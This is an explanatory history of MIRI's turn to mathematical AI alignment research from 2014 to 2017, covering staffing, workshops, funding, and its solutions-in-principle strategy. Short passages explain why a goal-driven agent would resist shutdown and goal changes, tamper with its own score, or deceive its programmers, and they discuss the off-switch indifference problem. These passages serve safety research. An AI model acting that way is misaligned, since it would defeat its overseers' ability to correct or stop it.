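# MIRI's turn to mathematical research on AI alignment, 2014–2017

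## What was MIRI, and why did it turn from outreach to mathematics?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of AI systems more intelligent than people. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and spent most of its first twelve years on writing, conferences and community-building. In 2013 it gave up much of that work in favour of mathematics. In December 2014 it set out a written research programme, the agent foundations agenda, first titled "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". The agenda was MIRI's main work until about 2017, when the institute also began trying other approaches.

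### The ideas behind the worry

A superintelligence is an AI system much better than the best humans in practically every field, including chemistry, programming and negotiation. A chess program does not qualify, however strong, because it can only play chess.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend. This is difficult because designers have to state the aim somehow, and the stated aim can differ from the intended one. For example, a cleaning robot that scores a point for every room in which its camera detects no mess can earn points by cleaning or by covering the camera. The term "alignment" came later. In the years up to 2013, the institute spoke of "Friendly AI", meaning an AI system with humane goals that stay stable as the system improves itself.

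Much of MIRI's mathematics uses decision theory to describe agents. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. An agent seldom knows which outcome an action will bring, so an idealised agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total. That total is the action's expected utility. Suppose a delivery robot's utility function gives 10 to a parcel that arrives on time, 6 to one that arrives late and 0 to one that never arrives. A short cut gets the parcel there on time with probability 0.7 and loses it with probability 0.3, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The main road always gets the parcel there late, so its expected utility is 6, and the robot takes the short cut. If the designer had rated a lost parcel at −10, the short cut's expected utility would have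 been 4 and the robot would have taken the main road.

Now give a very capable agent a harmless-looking utility function: one point for every digit of π it calculates. More computers mean more digits, so plans that acquire computers and electricity score higher than plans that do not. Switching the agent off would end the calculation, so plans that keep it running score higher too. And if its programmers propose to make it count digits of some other number, the agent rates the proposal by the function it has now, under which a future without π is worth nothing. The same reasoning works for making paperclips or curing diseases. This is why people at the institute held that almost any goal gives an agent reason to gather resources and to prevent changes to itself. (One can construct exceptions, such as an agent that scores points only while switched off, but nobody would have much use for one.)

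In its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the Singularity Institute warned that advanced AI might displace human civilisation without malice, as a side effect of using up the carbon, oxygen or physical space that people need to survive. The argument assumes that the system is an agent with a utility function, and critics challenged that assumption early.

### From building AI to fearing it

According to MIRI's *About MIRI* page, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty years old, and his co-founders Brian and Sabine Atkins originally aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as they could. Yudkowsky soon began writing about safety, and his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described the design features he thought a benevolent AI would need.

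Yudkowsky did not fully change his mind until late 2002, according to his September 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Looking back then at his AI proposals of 1997, he realised that, so far as they were coherent at all, they would have ended in catastrophe. Before that, he had accepted Friendly AI as a consideration without believing, on a gut level, that failure could happen. In its December 2012 newsletter, the institute claimed that it had warned of extinction from AI ever since its founding. Yudkowsky's recollection contradicts this, as does MIRI's later account, which dates his discovery of the problem to between 2000 and 2003.

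For most of the following decade the institute looked for supporters and potential researchers. From 2006 Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI, and the community blog LessWrong grew out of them. The institute also ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on AI and other future technologies, named after the hypothetical point at which machines overtake human intelligence and go on improving themselves. The summit first met at Stanford in May 2006, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute began hosting visiting fellows in 2009, and its staff developed courses to teach people to reason better.

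Some of the projects had little to do with AI. In a February 2011 interview, staff told Karnofsky (2011) that Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, was planning a panel of eminent experts to make sense of the academic literature on subjects such as nutrition.

### Karnofsky's critique

Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors. Supporters of the institute had repeatedly asked GiveWell to look at it. GiveWell (2010) had already said briefly on its blog that the risks of AI deserved serious discussion, but that the institute was not a strong choice for a donor. In May 2012 Karnofsky set out the reasons at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, which he posted on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would read it.

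He made three objections to the case for the work. He first supposed that the institute had built an AI with a "Friendly" utility function, had a proof that the function was safe, and had shown the proof to a hundred of the world's best-qualified people. Even then, he put the chance of disaster above 90%. The proof might rest on a wrong definition of safety, the values might be wrong in an unforeseen way, or the AI's picture of the world might be flawed. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

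Karnofsky then asked why an advanced AI should be an agent at all. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to drive it. He called such software a "tool". Both a tool and an agent can calculate which action would do best by some measure, but a tool shows the result to a person, whereas an agent carries out the action. He thought tools were much safer and were the normal form of software, and he complained that the institute had hardly discussed them.

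His remaining objection was that Friendliness theory might prove irrelevant. He argued that specialised AI could change the world so much before any superintelligence arrived that earlier theory would be useless, and he compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would be irrelevant or unimportant.

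The tool objection drew the most argument. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, one reply held that getting the mathematics right for a tool is not much easier than getting it right for an agent, even if "tool" sounds safer. A system administrator added that once a script reliably gave the right answer, the natural next step was to let it act by itself. Karnofsky had partly foreseen this. He granted that people might build agents in a race for power, but doubted that anyone so reckless would stop to apply a theory of Friendliness.

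He criticised the organisation just as harshly. It had few impressive endorsements, he wrote, and it avoided tests of its own competence while its supporters believed themselves unusually rational. Its stated purpose was to develop Friendly AI or the theory behind it, but it seemed to spend most of its time on other things. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080.

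The institute conceded much of this. Luke Muehlhauser, who had arrived as an intern in April 2011 and become executive director that November, read a draft and agreed that the complaints were generally either correct, especially on past competence, or wrong but never clearly answered in the institute's writing. In the comments he recalled that when he phoned the institute's advisers after his appointment, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote in the same comments that he "didn't have the ability to run this organization" and had known it.

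### The turn

The changes that followed were at most partly a response to Karnofsky, because some had begun before his critique appeared. Singularity University, a separate body that wanted the Summit, first approached the institute in late 2011, as Muehlhauser recounted in MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013). The institute announced the formal establishment of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which took over the reasoning courses, on 8 May 2012, three days before the critique. Karnofsky also had not asked for more theory of Friendliness, which he expected to be irrelevant. Still, the changes fit his complaint that the institute's activities did not match its goals, and the critique may well have strengthened a resolve that Muehlhauser already had.

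The Summit sale closed in December 2012, and most of the money went into a separate fund for Friendly AI researchers. In that month's newsletter, Muehlhauser announced a "pivot" to research. He wrote that movement-building had been necessary and had now produced enough supporters that the institute could find qualified researchers, if it could afford to hire them.

As part of the deal, the institute had to change its name to end the confusion with Singularity University. It announced the new name on 30 January in *We are now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (MIRI, 2013). It explained that it had chosen a bland name because researchers had said they would feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded narrow or partisan.

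At this stage "research" did not yet mean mathematics. MIRI turned that way at least partly because of an experiment. According to its blog of 7 March 2013, four people met for a workshop from 11 to 18 November 2012: Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google. MIRI mainly wanted to find out how large a team should be and whether the problem was tractable. The four developed a logic that assigns probabilities to statements, a result they thought was worth one to three papers. The logic offered a way around Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem that a formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences.

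MIRI made its choice of mathematics official in April 2013, after three months of planning and advice from more than twenty outsiders. *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (MIRI, 2013) gave two reasons for doing less outreach. More outreach might not achieve much, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and a new centre at Cambridge were now doing the same work with prestige that MIRI could not match.

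To decide which research to do, MIRI sorted the open problems of Friendly AI into mathematics problems, which could be stated precisely, and philosophy problems, which nobody yet knew how to state that way. How to work out what humans really value was a philosophy problem. The mathematics problems included the "Löbian obstacle", a difficulty that arises when a system that reasons by proof tries to justify changes to itself. MIRI hoped that the philosophy problems would in time become mathematics problems, just as Claude Shannon's work of 1948 had turned the vague notion of information into a mathematical one.

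MIRI started with the mathematics for largely practical reasons. Good strategic research, on how AI will develop and what to do about it, was hard to buy, because few people could do it and most earlier analysis existed only in conversation. MIRI also believed it had an advantage in the technical work, where Yudkowsky had done more than anyone. And academics would take up a precise mathematical problem far more readily than a speculative argument about the future. For example, the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers had commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it.

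MIRI counted it an advantage that a mathematician could enjoy such a problem without thinking it socially important. For the same reason, a mathematician's interest is no evidence that the problem matters for safety, and the strategy offered little support for that beyond MIRI's own judgement. MIRI was sensible to keep the plan small, given how much was uncertain. Further workshops would cost about $5,000 each, and MIRI preferred to learn from them how to produce such research before hiring more researchers.

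MIRI's leaders also had somewhat different reasons. In October 2013 Karnofsky met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky together with Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who both made careers in machine learning. The transcript is Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). (Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving, later evaluated and supported MIRI's work.) Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so MIRI should. Muehlhauser agreed but gave more weight to other reasons. He said that technical work attracted abler people, and he wanted those people thinking about strategy too. He also expected some strategic insights to come only from trying to design a safe system.

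Steinhardt was not sure mathematicians had the best skills for the job, and he doubted that designers had to build safety in from the ground up. Muehlhauser himself thought the quickest route to human-level AI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms, and that anyone who put safety first would build something quite different.

Around 2014, the leading AI systems each did one kind of job, such as labelling photographs or recognising speech. Much of the progress came from deep learning, in which a program adjusts millions of numbers to fit examples and nobody writes the rules it ends up following. Amodei guessed in the October conversation that a machine might match human vision "within 10 or 20 years".

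MIRI continued some of its work on strategy and explanation after the turn to mathematics. In its review of 2013, it counted eight papers, four book chapters, 23 blog posts and 16 expert interviews of this kind, and it planned more interviews for 2014. It had no single published plan for the mathematics until the agenda came out in December 2014, almost two years after the pivot. Muehlhauser was still director then. Soares succeeded him in June 2015 and ran the institute for most of the time that it followed that plan.

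## Who did the research, and how were they recruited and paid?

According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, only one of its five full-time staff, Yudkowsky, was doing research at the end of 2013, as MIRI turned to mathematics. The other four ran the organisation. Muehlhauser defended this ratio in the same review, writing that administrators were easier to find than researchers, so MIRI should hire enough of them to free its researchers from grant proposals and event planning. By July 2017 MIRI had about nine researchers, and it had met nearly all the new ones at its own workshops.

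### The workshops of 2013

After the four-person experiment of November 2012, MIRI held five workshops in 2013. The first lasted three weeks in April. Twelve people attended, but only five stayed throughout. They worked on many problems at once because MIRI wanted to learn quickly which problems were tractable and which people were likely to contribute. The other four each lasted a week, had 8 to 13 participants and covered narrower subjects. All five workshops began with a day or two of tutorials.

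The April workshop made progress on three problems, including how programs that can read each other's source code might cooperate. The July workshop achieved less per day. The December participants produced enough material for seven short technical reports, several of which built on the July and November workshops, according to MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013).

Thirty-five researchers took part during the year. Fifteen had a PhD, nine of them in mathematics, but only three held a faculty post of assistant professor or higher. Almost all were under 30 and had published little. Muehlhauser thought MIRI needed more experienced people, who would know the related results and how to write for peer review. The leading researchers he hoped to work with commonly complained that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or that they could not follow it without more effort than they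 were willing to spend.

The workshops let MIRI see how people worked before it offered them jobs. Between June and December 2013, it received 227 serious applications to attend, and by the time of the review it had judged 60 of the applicants promising. Twenty-three of those 60 attended a workshop that year, and about half of these attendees had little or no previous contact with MIRI.

MIRI later hired many of the participants listed on its *Research Workshops* page. Five of the eleven outsiders at the April 2013 workshop later took full-time research jobs at MIRI: Benya Fallenstein, Patrick LaVictoire, Jessica Taylor, Andrew Critch and Marcello Herreshoff. Two others, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, later reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy. All ten research fellows MIRI hired between 2014 and mid-2017 had first attended at least one workshop.

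MIRI was therefore choosing its staff from people who already found its questions worth asking. Muehlhauser had some reason to prefer them. The workshops had led to less independent work by outsiders than he had hoped, and he found that the most useful results came from people thinking about Friendly AI, not just about an interesting piece of mathematics. This counted against a hope in the 2013 strategy that academics would take up the problems for their own sake. Choosing staff this way also meant that few recruits were likely to question whether the problems mattered.

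### From Muehlhauser to Soares

Nate Soares was a software engineer at Google when he began working through the textbooks on MIRI's list of recommended courses. Muehlhauser wrote that Soares could not have attended a workshop in 2013 without that study. Soares attended the December workshop, and MIRI offered him a job soon afterwards. He and Fallenstein both started in April 2014. When MIRI announced the two hires, it mentioned Soares's writing among his contributions at the workshop and noted that Fallenstein had already attended four workshops.

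MIRI held only one workshop in 2014, so that its researchers could write up existing results and the institute could concentrate on recruiting. In MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), Muehlhauser judged that the research programme had grown less than he intended despite the 2014 hires, mostly because MIRI had too few staff to start new recruitment projects.

On 6 May 2015 Muehlhauser announced that he was leaving for a research post at GiveWell, whose co-director had harshly criticised the institute three years earlier. He explained in *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* that he wanted to do research and had been reluctant to give it up for the directorship in 2011. He and the rest of the board unanimously chose Soares to succeed him. He praised Soares's technical ability, strategic judgement and speed at learning new skills. Soares took over on 1 June (Muehlhauser 2015, *June 2015 Newsletter*),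 less than eighteen months after his first workshop.

Soares had never held a professional leadership role, though he had led a robotics team, managed two volunteer theatres and co-founded "a startup or two". In *Introductions*, he said that in his year as a researcher he had written a dozen papers, half of them as primary author, and that six of the twelve were for the agent foundations agenda. He named growing the research team as one of his top priorities and announced that Taylor would join in August.

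His plans became more specific that summer. MIRI aimed for a core research team of about ten and wanted to hire one or two specialists in type theory, a branch of logic used in computer-checked proofs. It also wanted to pay professors to visit for the summer, have outsiders review its research, and publish in more prestigious venues. Muehlhauser had issued a strategic plan in mid-2014. Under Soares, MIRI published several plans and chose between them based on the result of its summer fundraiser, according to MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016).

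### Hires and departures

MIRI hired four research fellows in 2015. Because Soares gave up research when he became director, the research team grew from three people to six. Critch, the third to arrive, was a mathematician who had traded at the firm Jane Street and co-founded CFAR, as MIRI's *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced. Scott Garrabrant, who had a doctorate in combinatorics, joined in December. MIRI deliberately slowed hiring in 2016 to settle the newcomers in. Its one new researcher that year was Ryan Carey, who joined in September as an assistant research fellow. Unlike research fellows, who had permanent posts, assistant fellows had fixed terms of one or two years.

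Herreshoff and Sam Eisenstat both came from Google in April 2017. MIRI (2017) described Herreshoff as one of its earliest collaborators; he had been one of the four people at the first workshop. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen joined next, on leave from a doctoral programme, according to The Org's *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen* page. MIRI announced in its *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) that these three and Abram Demski were new full-time researchers and that LaVictoire and Taylor had left. Their departures weakened the machine-learning work MIRI had begun in 2016.

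| Researcher | Full-time at MIRI | Training or earlier work | First workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benya Fallenstein | From April 2014 | Bachelor's in mathematics, Vienna; later at Bristol | April 2013 |
| Nate Soares | From April 2014; director from June 2015 | Software engineer, Google | December 2013 |
| Patrick LaVictoire | March 2015 to mid-2017 | University of Wisconsin; the search startup Quixey | April 2013 |
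| Jessica Taylor | August 2015 to mid-2017 | Stanford | April 2013 |
| Andrew Critch | From September 2015; at UC Berkeley by November 2017 | PhD, UC Berkeley; trader, Jane Street | April 2013 |
| Scott Garrabrant | From December 2015 | PhD in mathematics, UCLA | May 2015 |
| Marcello Herreshoff | From April 2017 | Bachelor's in mathematics, Stanford; five years as a software engineer, Google | November 2012 |
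| Sam Eisenstat | From April 2017 | Pure mathematics, Waterloo; deep learning, Google | May 2015 |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | From June 2017 | Bachelor's in mathematics, Chicago; doctoral study in logic, UC Berkeley | Before August 2016 |
| Abram Demski | By July 2017 | University of Southern California | July 2013 |

Not everyone MIRI recruited joined. Mihály Bárász, another of the four at the first workshop, accepted a post in 2015. In October 2016 MIRI still expected him to join, but he was not among the four new researchers of July 2017. MIRI also won $75,000 for a project with Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at UC Berkeley, on AI systems that accept correction, but had to cancel it because it could not fill the postdoctoral post in time. In March 2017 MIRI had seven researchers and expected to have ten within three or four months. After four arrivals and two departures, it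 had about nine.

MIRI grew slowly partly because it wanted an unusual kind of person. In an online question session in October 2016 (MIRI 2016), Taylor described the ideal recruit as someone who could think about a hard philosophical problem and state parts of it mathematically. Soares added that the person should have a view of the whole alignment problem and use it to choose what to work on. In the same session, MIRI said its staff worked 40 to 50 hours a week on average, with some working 60 to 100 at busy times. It gave these figures little weight because researchers also have ideas away from their desks. Garrabrant, for example, thought of logical induction, MIRI's best-known method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, on his walk to work.

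### Groups, fellowships, a colloquium and a forum

MIRI also tried to familiarise more people with its research problems. In May 2014, MIRI (2014) offered to pay for workshops that mathematicians, computer scientists and formal philosophers organised themselves, under the name MIRIx. A workshop could be several days of research on one problem, or just friends reading MIRI's papers, working at whiteboards and going out to dinner. MIRI would sometimes send a researcher to the first meeting to give tutorials. By March 2015 there were 14 active groups, and about 85 people had attended at least one event. MIRI sponsored 36 more events that year and began paying the most productive participants for part-time work.

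MIRI also had "research associates", collaborators who mostly worked elsewhere and had mostly been unpaid. After its summer 2015 fundraiser, MIRI began paying them for substantial research. Demski, Benson-Tilsen and Garrabrant were all research associates before they joined full-time.

Between May and August 2015 MIRI ran six three-day introductory workshops, each on one topic from the agenda. Three were on decision theory, two on logical uncertainty (uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but have not yet been worked out) and one on how to reason about an agent smarter than oneself. Each had between nine and eleven participants, including the same four people from MIRI. At the first workshop, Garrabrant proposed a conjecture that used the length of proofs to make sense of what would follow if an agent acted differently. Eisenstat, who also attended, showed that the conjecture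 and a later revision of it were false, and within two years MIRI had hired both researchers.

In 2015, MIRI sponsored a three-week Summer Fellows programme, which CFAR ran. One full-time and two part-time researchers came to MIRI through it, according to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016). The 2016 programme lasted 16 days and had 14 participants, from undergraduates to assistant professors. They began with a four-day CFAR retreat, took a two-day course on MIRI's agenda and worked together on research problems for three days. They spent the last three days practising forecasting, talking individually with MIRI's researchers and planning.

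The colloquium of 2016 had a different audience. MIRI's plan to host visiting professors had turned into a series of talks and workshops, which it ran at its Berkeley office with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from 27 May to 17 June. More than 50 people from 25 institutions attended, with about 15 present on a typical day. The speakers included Russell and other established academics who did not work on MIRI's agenda. Each week had its own theme, as MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* page sets out:

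- making AI systems' reasoning transparent
- making their failures mild and easy to detect
- specifying what people want from them
- modelling how agents affect their surroundings and one another

The workshop on specifying what people want drew the most excitement, although MIRI had given that subject low priority in its own research the year before. Attendees started some collaborations and helped build safety tests for OpenAI Gym, a collection of environments in which programs learn by trial and error. Some thought the event needed more structure, and MIRI decided to make later ones shorter and more focused. The two institutes had also met earlier that May, when ten people from MIRI flew to Oxford for a week-long workshop, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016*.

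In 2015 MIRI launched the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a public website where researchers could post results and discuss one another's work. MIRI's staff and collaborators wrote 139 posts there in the first year. Some of the work appeared nowhere else for a long time. For example, Kosoy, a research associate, posted a large body of work on logical uncertainty there before any of it was formally published.

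### Income, spending and reserves

Donations paid for nearly all of this. The totals come mainly from MIRI's annual reviews and its statements to funders.

| Year | Contributions | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.24 million | $0.95 million |
| 2015 | $1.58 million | $1.65 million |
| 2016 | $2.29 million | $1.73 million |
| 2017 | $3.16 million by early December | about $1.9 million |

The 2014 spending figure comes from the tax filing that Civic Intelligence reproduces. The filing lists revenue of $1.13 million for that year, somewhat less than the contributions in MIRI's own review. MIRI changed its accounting method during the year, which may explain part of the gap.

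In 2014 MIRI depended heavily on a few rich supporters. The Thiel Foundation gave about $250,000, including matching funds, and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb about $105,000. Peter Thiel stopped giving in 2015, but that summer MIRI held its largest fundraiser yet, which raised $631,957 from 263 donors, according to Soares (2015) in *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, also granted MIRI $250,000 over three years. The grant was to pay for three workshops and several researcher-years of work, according to MIRI's *July 2015 Newsletter* (2015). It came from a $10 million donation by Elon Musk, according to MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* page.

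In 2016 MIRI replaced its summer and winter fundraisers with a single one in the autumn. It raised $589,248 from 251 donors, short of its $750,000 target, and donors made up the difference in November and December. MIRI's income still rose by 44% over the year, largely because of a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy. *2016 in review* (2017) also reported unusual loyalty among MIRI's existing supporters, whose gifts came to 89% of what the 2015 donors had given.

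MIRI (2015) put the organization's reserves at twelve months' spending as of January 2016. Open Philanthropy examined the accounts later that year and found reserves of between $2.4 million and $2.6 million, against a budget of about $2 million. Soares told Open Philanthropy that with $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves, he would spend no additional time on fundraising. That budget would pay for nine core researchers, compared with six at the time, and a larger supporting staff of four to eight researchers plus people for operations, fundraising and security. He would put anything beyond that into prizes for solving open problems in AI safety, up to $5 million.

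By the end of 2017, MIRI needed staff more than money. It had received $1.01 million from an investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum and a larger grant from Open Philanthropy, yet it spent less than the $2.1–2.5 million it had forecast because more researchers had left than it expected. In its December fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) dropped its earlier limit of 13 to 17 research staff. It hoped to hire about ten more within two years, mostly software engineers, and was generally willing to pay excellent candidates whatever salary they needed. Its first two engineers were Jesse Liptrap, a mathematician who had spent four years at Google, and Nick Tarleton, who had attended the first Summer Fellows programme.

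## Why did MIRI want solutions in principle before practical ones?

MIRI's agenda was mostly a search for solutions in principle, meaning methods that would work given unlimited computing power, whether or not anyone could run them in practice. Soares gave the fullest defence of this choice in So8res (2015), *MIRI's Approach*, which he posted on LessWrong under that username in July 2015, his second month as director. Much of the same case had appeared in Soares and Fallenstein (2014), *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, which introduced the agenda.

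### Why testing was not enough

Engineers usually find mistakes by testing a system and then fix them, which works if they get another try. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might do catastrophic damage or resist correction, so its designers would need to be confident before they switched it on. Soares thought extensive testing was essential for this but could not be enough.

Soares's example was a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell. They used a program that evolves designs by trial and selection to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One circuit had no capacitors, which human designers rely on. It used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. It would have been useless in a room without computers. If the researchers had tested their program only in a simulation, with just the features they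 thought relevant, they would never have noticed that it could fail this way. Soares expected a smarter-than-human system to find many more solutions that its designers had not imagined.

Soares and Fallenstein concluded that designers also need a formal understanding of the system. This means knowing precisely what problem the system is meant to solve and why this particular system should solve it. Nobody can work out the second part until there is a system to study, but people can work on the first part decades ahead, and MIRI started there.

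They admitted that in many fields application had come before theory, but argued that where mistakes can cost lives, it is "crucial that the theory come first". The revised agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), softened this to require only that "certain theoretical insights" come first.

### The chess analogy

MIRI's favourite illustration was the history of computer chess. In April 1836 Edgar Allan Poe published an essay (reprinted in Pollin 1997, *April 1836 (Texts)*) about a touring "automaton" that seemed to play chess. Poe compared it with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. In a calculation, each step follows inevitably from the one before, so Poe could imagine gears carrying it out. But "no one move in chess necessarily follows upon any one other", and the opponent's choices would disrupt any fixed sequence.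 Poe concluded that a mind must be operating the automaton. A chess master was indeed hiding inside, but Poe was wrong to think that no machine could play chess.

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) described how a machine could play perfectly. The machine lists all its possible moves, then all the opponent's replies, and so on until every line of play ends in a win, loss or draw. This branching structure is called a game tree. The machine then works backwards from the endings to find its best first move, assuming that each side always picks its best move. It does not need to predict the opponent's moves, because it has a reply to every possible one.

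No computer could run this method. Shannon estimated that there are 10^120 lines of play, based on about 30 legal moves in a typical position and about 40 moves by each side. A machine that checked a million of them per second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

Shannon's practical version looks only a few moves ahead and then estimates how good each position is. The estimate counts a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, with small adjustments for things like weak pawns. If White has three possible moves, and Black's best replies would leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, White plays the first.

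A chess program can't search the whole game tree, so it uses a score as a substitute for the result a full search would find. Knowing this, a programmer can ask when the score will be misleading. For example, Shannon noticed that halfway through an exchange of queens, one side is briefly a queen ahead, which makes the score meaningless. His remedy was to follow the exchange to its end before scoring the position. Soares and Fallenstein thought it would be hard to justify confidence in any such shortcut without first understanding game trees.

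A practical solution can come long after a solution in principle. *Mechanical Turk (example)*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas about alignment, puts the gap for chess at 47 years, ending in 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion. Another Arbital article, *Unbounded analysis*, says that Shannon's outline would have helped Poe but Deep Blue's complicated code would not have.

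Shannon's paper contains evidence of two limits to the analogy. In 1914 Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a machine that could force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king. That ending requires only a short set of rules, so a machine was playing some chess 36 years before Shannon's paper. Shannon also chose chess partly because its rules and goal are sharply defined. Nobody could define what people want from a superintelligence as clearly as checkmate, and finding such definitions was a large part of MIRI's problem.

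### The test of unlimited computing power

MIRI found its research problems by asking what it would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. It usually simplified the challenge by assuming unlimited computing power. Any program that works on an ordinary computer also works on a larger one. So if nobody can write a program for some task even for a computer the size of Jupiter, the task requires a new idea, and faster hardware or more efficient code will not be enough.

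Soares gave an example of a task that passes the test. An indestructible box displays a picture and questions about it, then scores the computer's answers. The computer can consider every program, up to some length, that might produce the box's behaviour. It discards the programs that do not fit what it has seen, gives more weight to the simpler of the remaining ones, and chooses the answers that they predict will score highest. AIXI, an idealised agent designed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, works in roughly this way. The box has to be indestructible because otherwise the best-scoring plan would probably be to open it and tamper with the score.

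Suppose the same computer had robotic factories and the goal of making as much diamond as possible. It would receive no score for the amount of diamond, so it would have to look inside its own model of the world, find the carbon atoms and check how they are bonded. It would also have to keep recognising diamond after discovering that atoms are made of protons, neutrons and electrons. AIXI cannot do this, because it uses its candidate programs only to predict observations and scores and never looks inside them. In 2015 nobody knew how to write the diamond program for a computer of any size.

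Soares regarded deep learning as a powerful tool for problems that people already knew how to solve by brute force but could not solve in practice. MIRI left such problems to other AI researchers, most of whom were working on them.

If we cannot solve a problem with unlimited computing power, we certainly cannot solve it with less. But this does not show that a solution requiring unlimited computing power is the best first step towards a practical one. Soares took his evidence for that claim mostly from history.

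### How MIRI chose among the problems

The test produced far more problems than MIRI's three researchers of July 2015 could study. Soares and Fallenstein used four criteria to choose among them:

- Tractable: researchers could make progress immediately, without a working design for a superintelligence.
- Uncrowded: few people were studying the problem, and ordinary AI research might not solve it. The agenda left out program verification, which uses proofs to check software, because many people already worked on it.
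- Focused on alignment: a solution would help people build aligned systems in particular, and not just more intelligent ones.
- Unsafe to hand over to an AI: people would have to solve the problem themselves before they could trust an AI's work on it. A capable automated engineer could improve computer vision even if its own vision was poor. But nobody could safely ask a system that has reasons to deceive its programmers to remove those reasons.

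MIRI's problems met the third criterion least clearly. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded to some people like general AI theory, and that progress on them might make any intelligent system easier to build. They replied that such progress would make aligned systems "drastically easier" to design ("markedly easier" in the revised agenda). They did not say how to compare the two effects.

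### What MIRI counted as progress

In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked experts to review several of MIRI's papers. Before the reviews, Yudkowsky explained in an email how he thought about progress. Soares (2016) published excerpts from the email in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*.

Yudkowsky's example was an AI with an off switch. At first, people joke that it might be dangerous to be the one holding the switch. Then somebody realises that nobody knows how to make an agent indifferent to whether anyone presses the switch. Next, somebody solves the problem for an agent with unlimited computing power. Much later, somebody finds a solution that works with the machine learning of the day.

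Yudkowsky thought that progress in AI safety at the time consisted mainly of conceptual clarity. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute had proposed a way to make agents indifferent, and Yudkowsky and Fallenstein found that it "completely failed to work". Yudkowsky still counted this as a lot of progress, because a student who knew of the proposal and its failure would not build such a system without solving the problem first.

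He was suspicious of difficult proofs, and if MIRI's solution to a problem looked hard, he took this as a sign that its researchers were "flailing around" in a subject they did not yet understand. He expected the techniques that would eventually make AI safe to have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long, that a reviewer would think obvious. He compared them to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's models of cause and effect, which have a simple central idea despite the complicated theorems about it. He thought only the simple parts of MIRI's solutions would carry over to real AI systems.

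This view made MIRI's work hard for outsiders to judge. Academics often treat the difficulty of a proof as a sign of its worth, but Yudkowsky thought difficulty meant little or even counted against a result. An easy result could be a simple core or a trivial observation, and he gave reviewers no way to tell which. He said this before the reviews, so it was not an excuse for bad ones. Soares admitted in his comments that MIRI chose problems partly on "inchoate mathematical intuitions", which it had found very hard to explain to Open Philanthropy. He hoped these intuitions would become easier to judge once MIRI had a record of solving problems or failing to.

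### Has theory usually come first?

Soares claimed that people have a reasonably good record of developing theory decades before they need it. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church worked out what computers could do before anyone had built a modern one. *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering* gives a security example, covert channels, which are hidden ways of passing information that a system's designers never intended. Researchers studied these successfully decades before anyone saw one in real use. This is the closest case to what MIRI hoped to do, because the theory addressed a danger that had not yet appeared.

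Soares thought probability theory was a particularly good analogy. For hundreds of years, people who tried to formalise uncertainty ran into paradoxes, until Andrey Kolmogorov gave the subject firm foundations. But the theory had developed alongside practice, and gamblers and insurers had been calculating probabilities for more than two centuries when Kolmogorov published his axioms in 1933.

Deep learning is a clear case of practice coming before theory. Soares himself wrote that researchers were making neural networks more capable without a theory of why they worked so well. In the comments on his essay, he and a reader, Jacob Cannell, disagreed about an earlier example, the "expert systems" of the 1970s, which reasoned from large collections of hand-written rules. Soares said that Pearl and others had replaced a whole class of these improvised methods with a proper theory of probability.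 Cannell replied that this had happened in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis. He said that improvised systems had lasted for decades in robotics, vision and speech recognition, until neural networks began to replace them.

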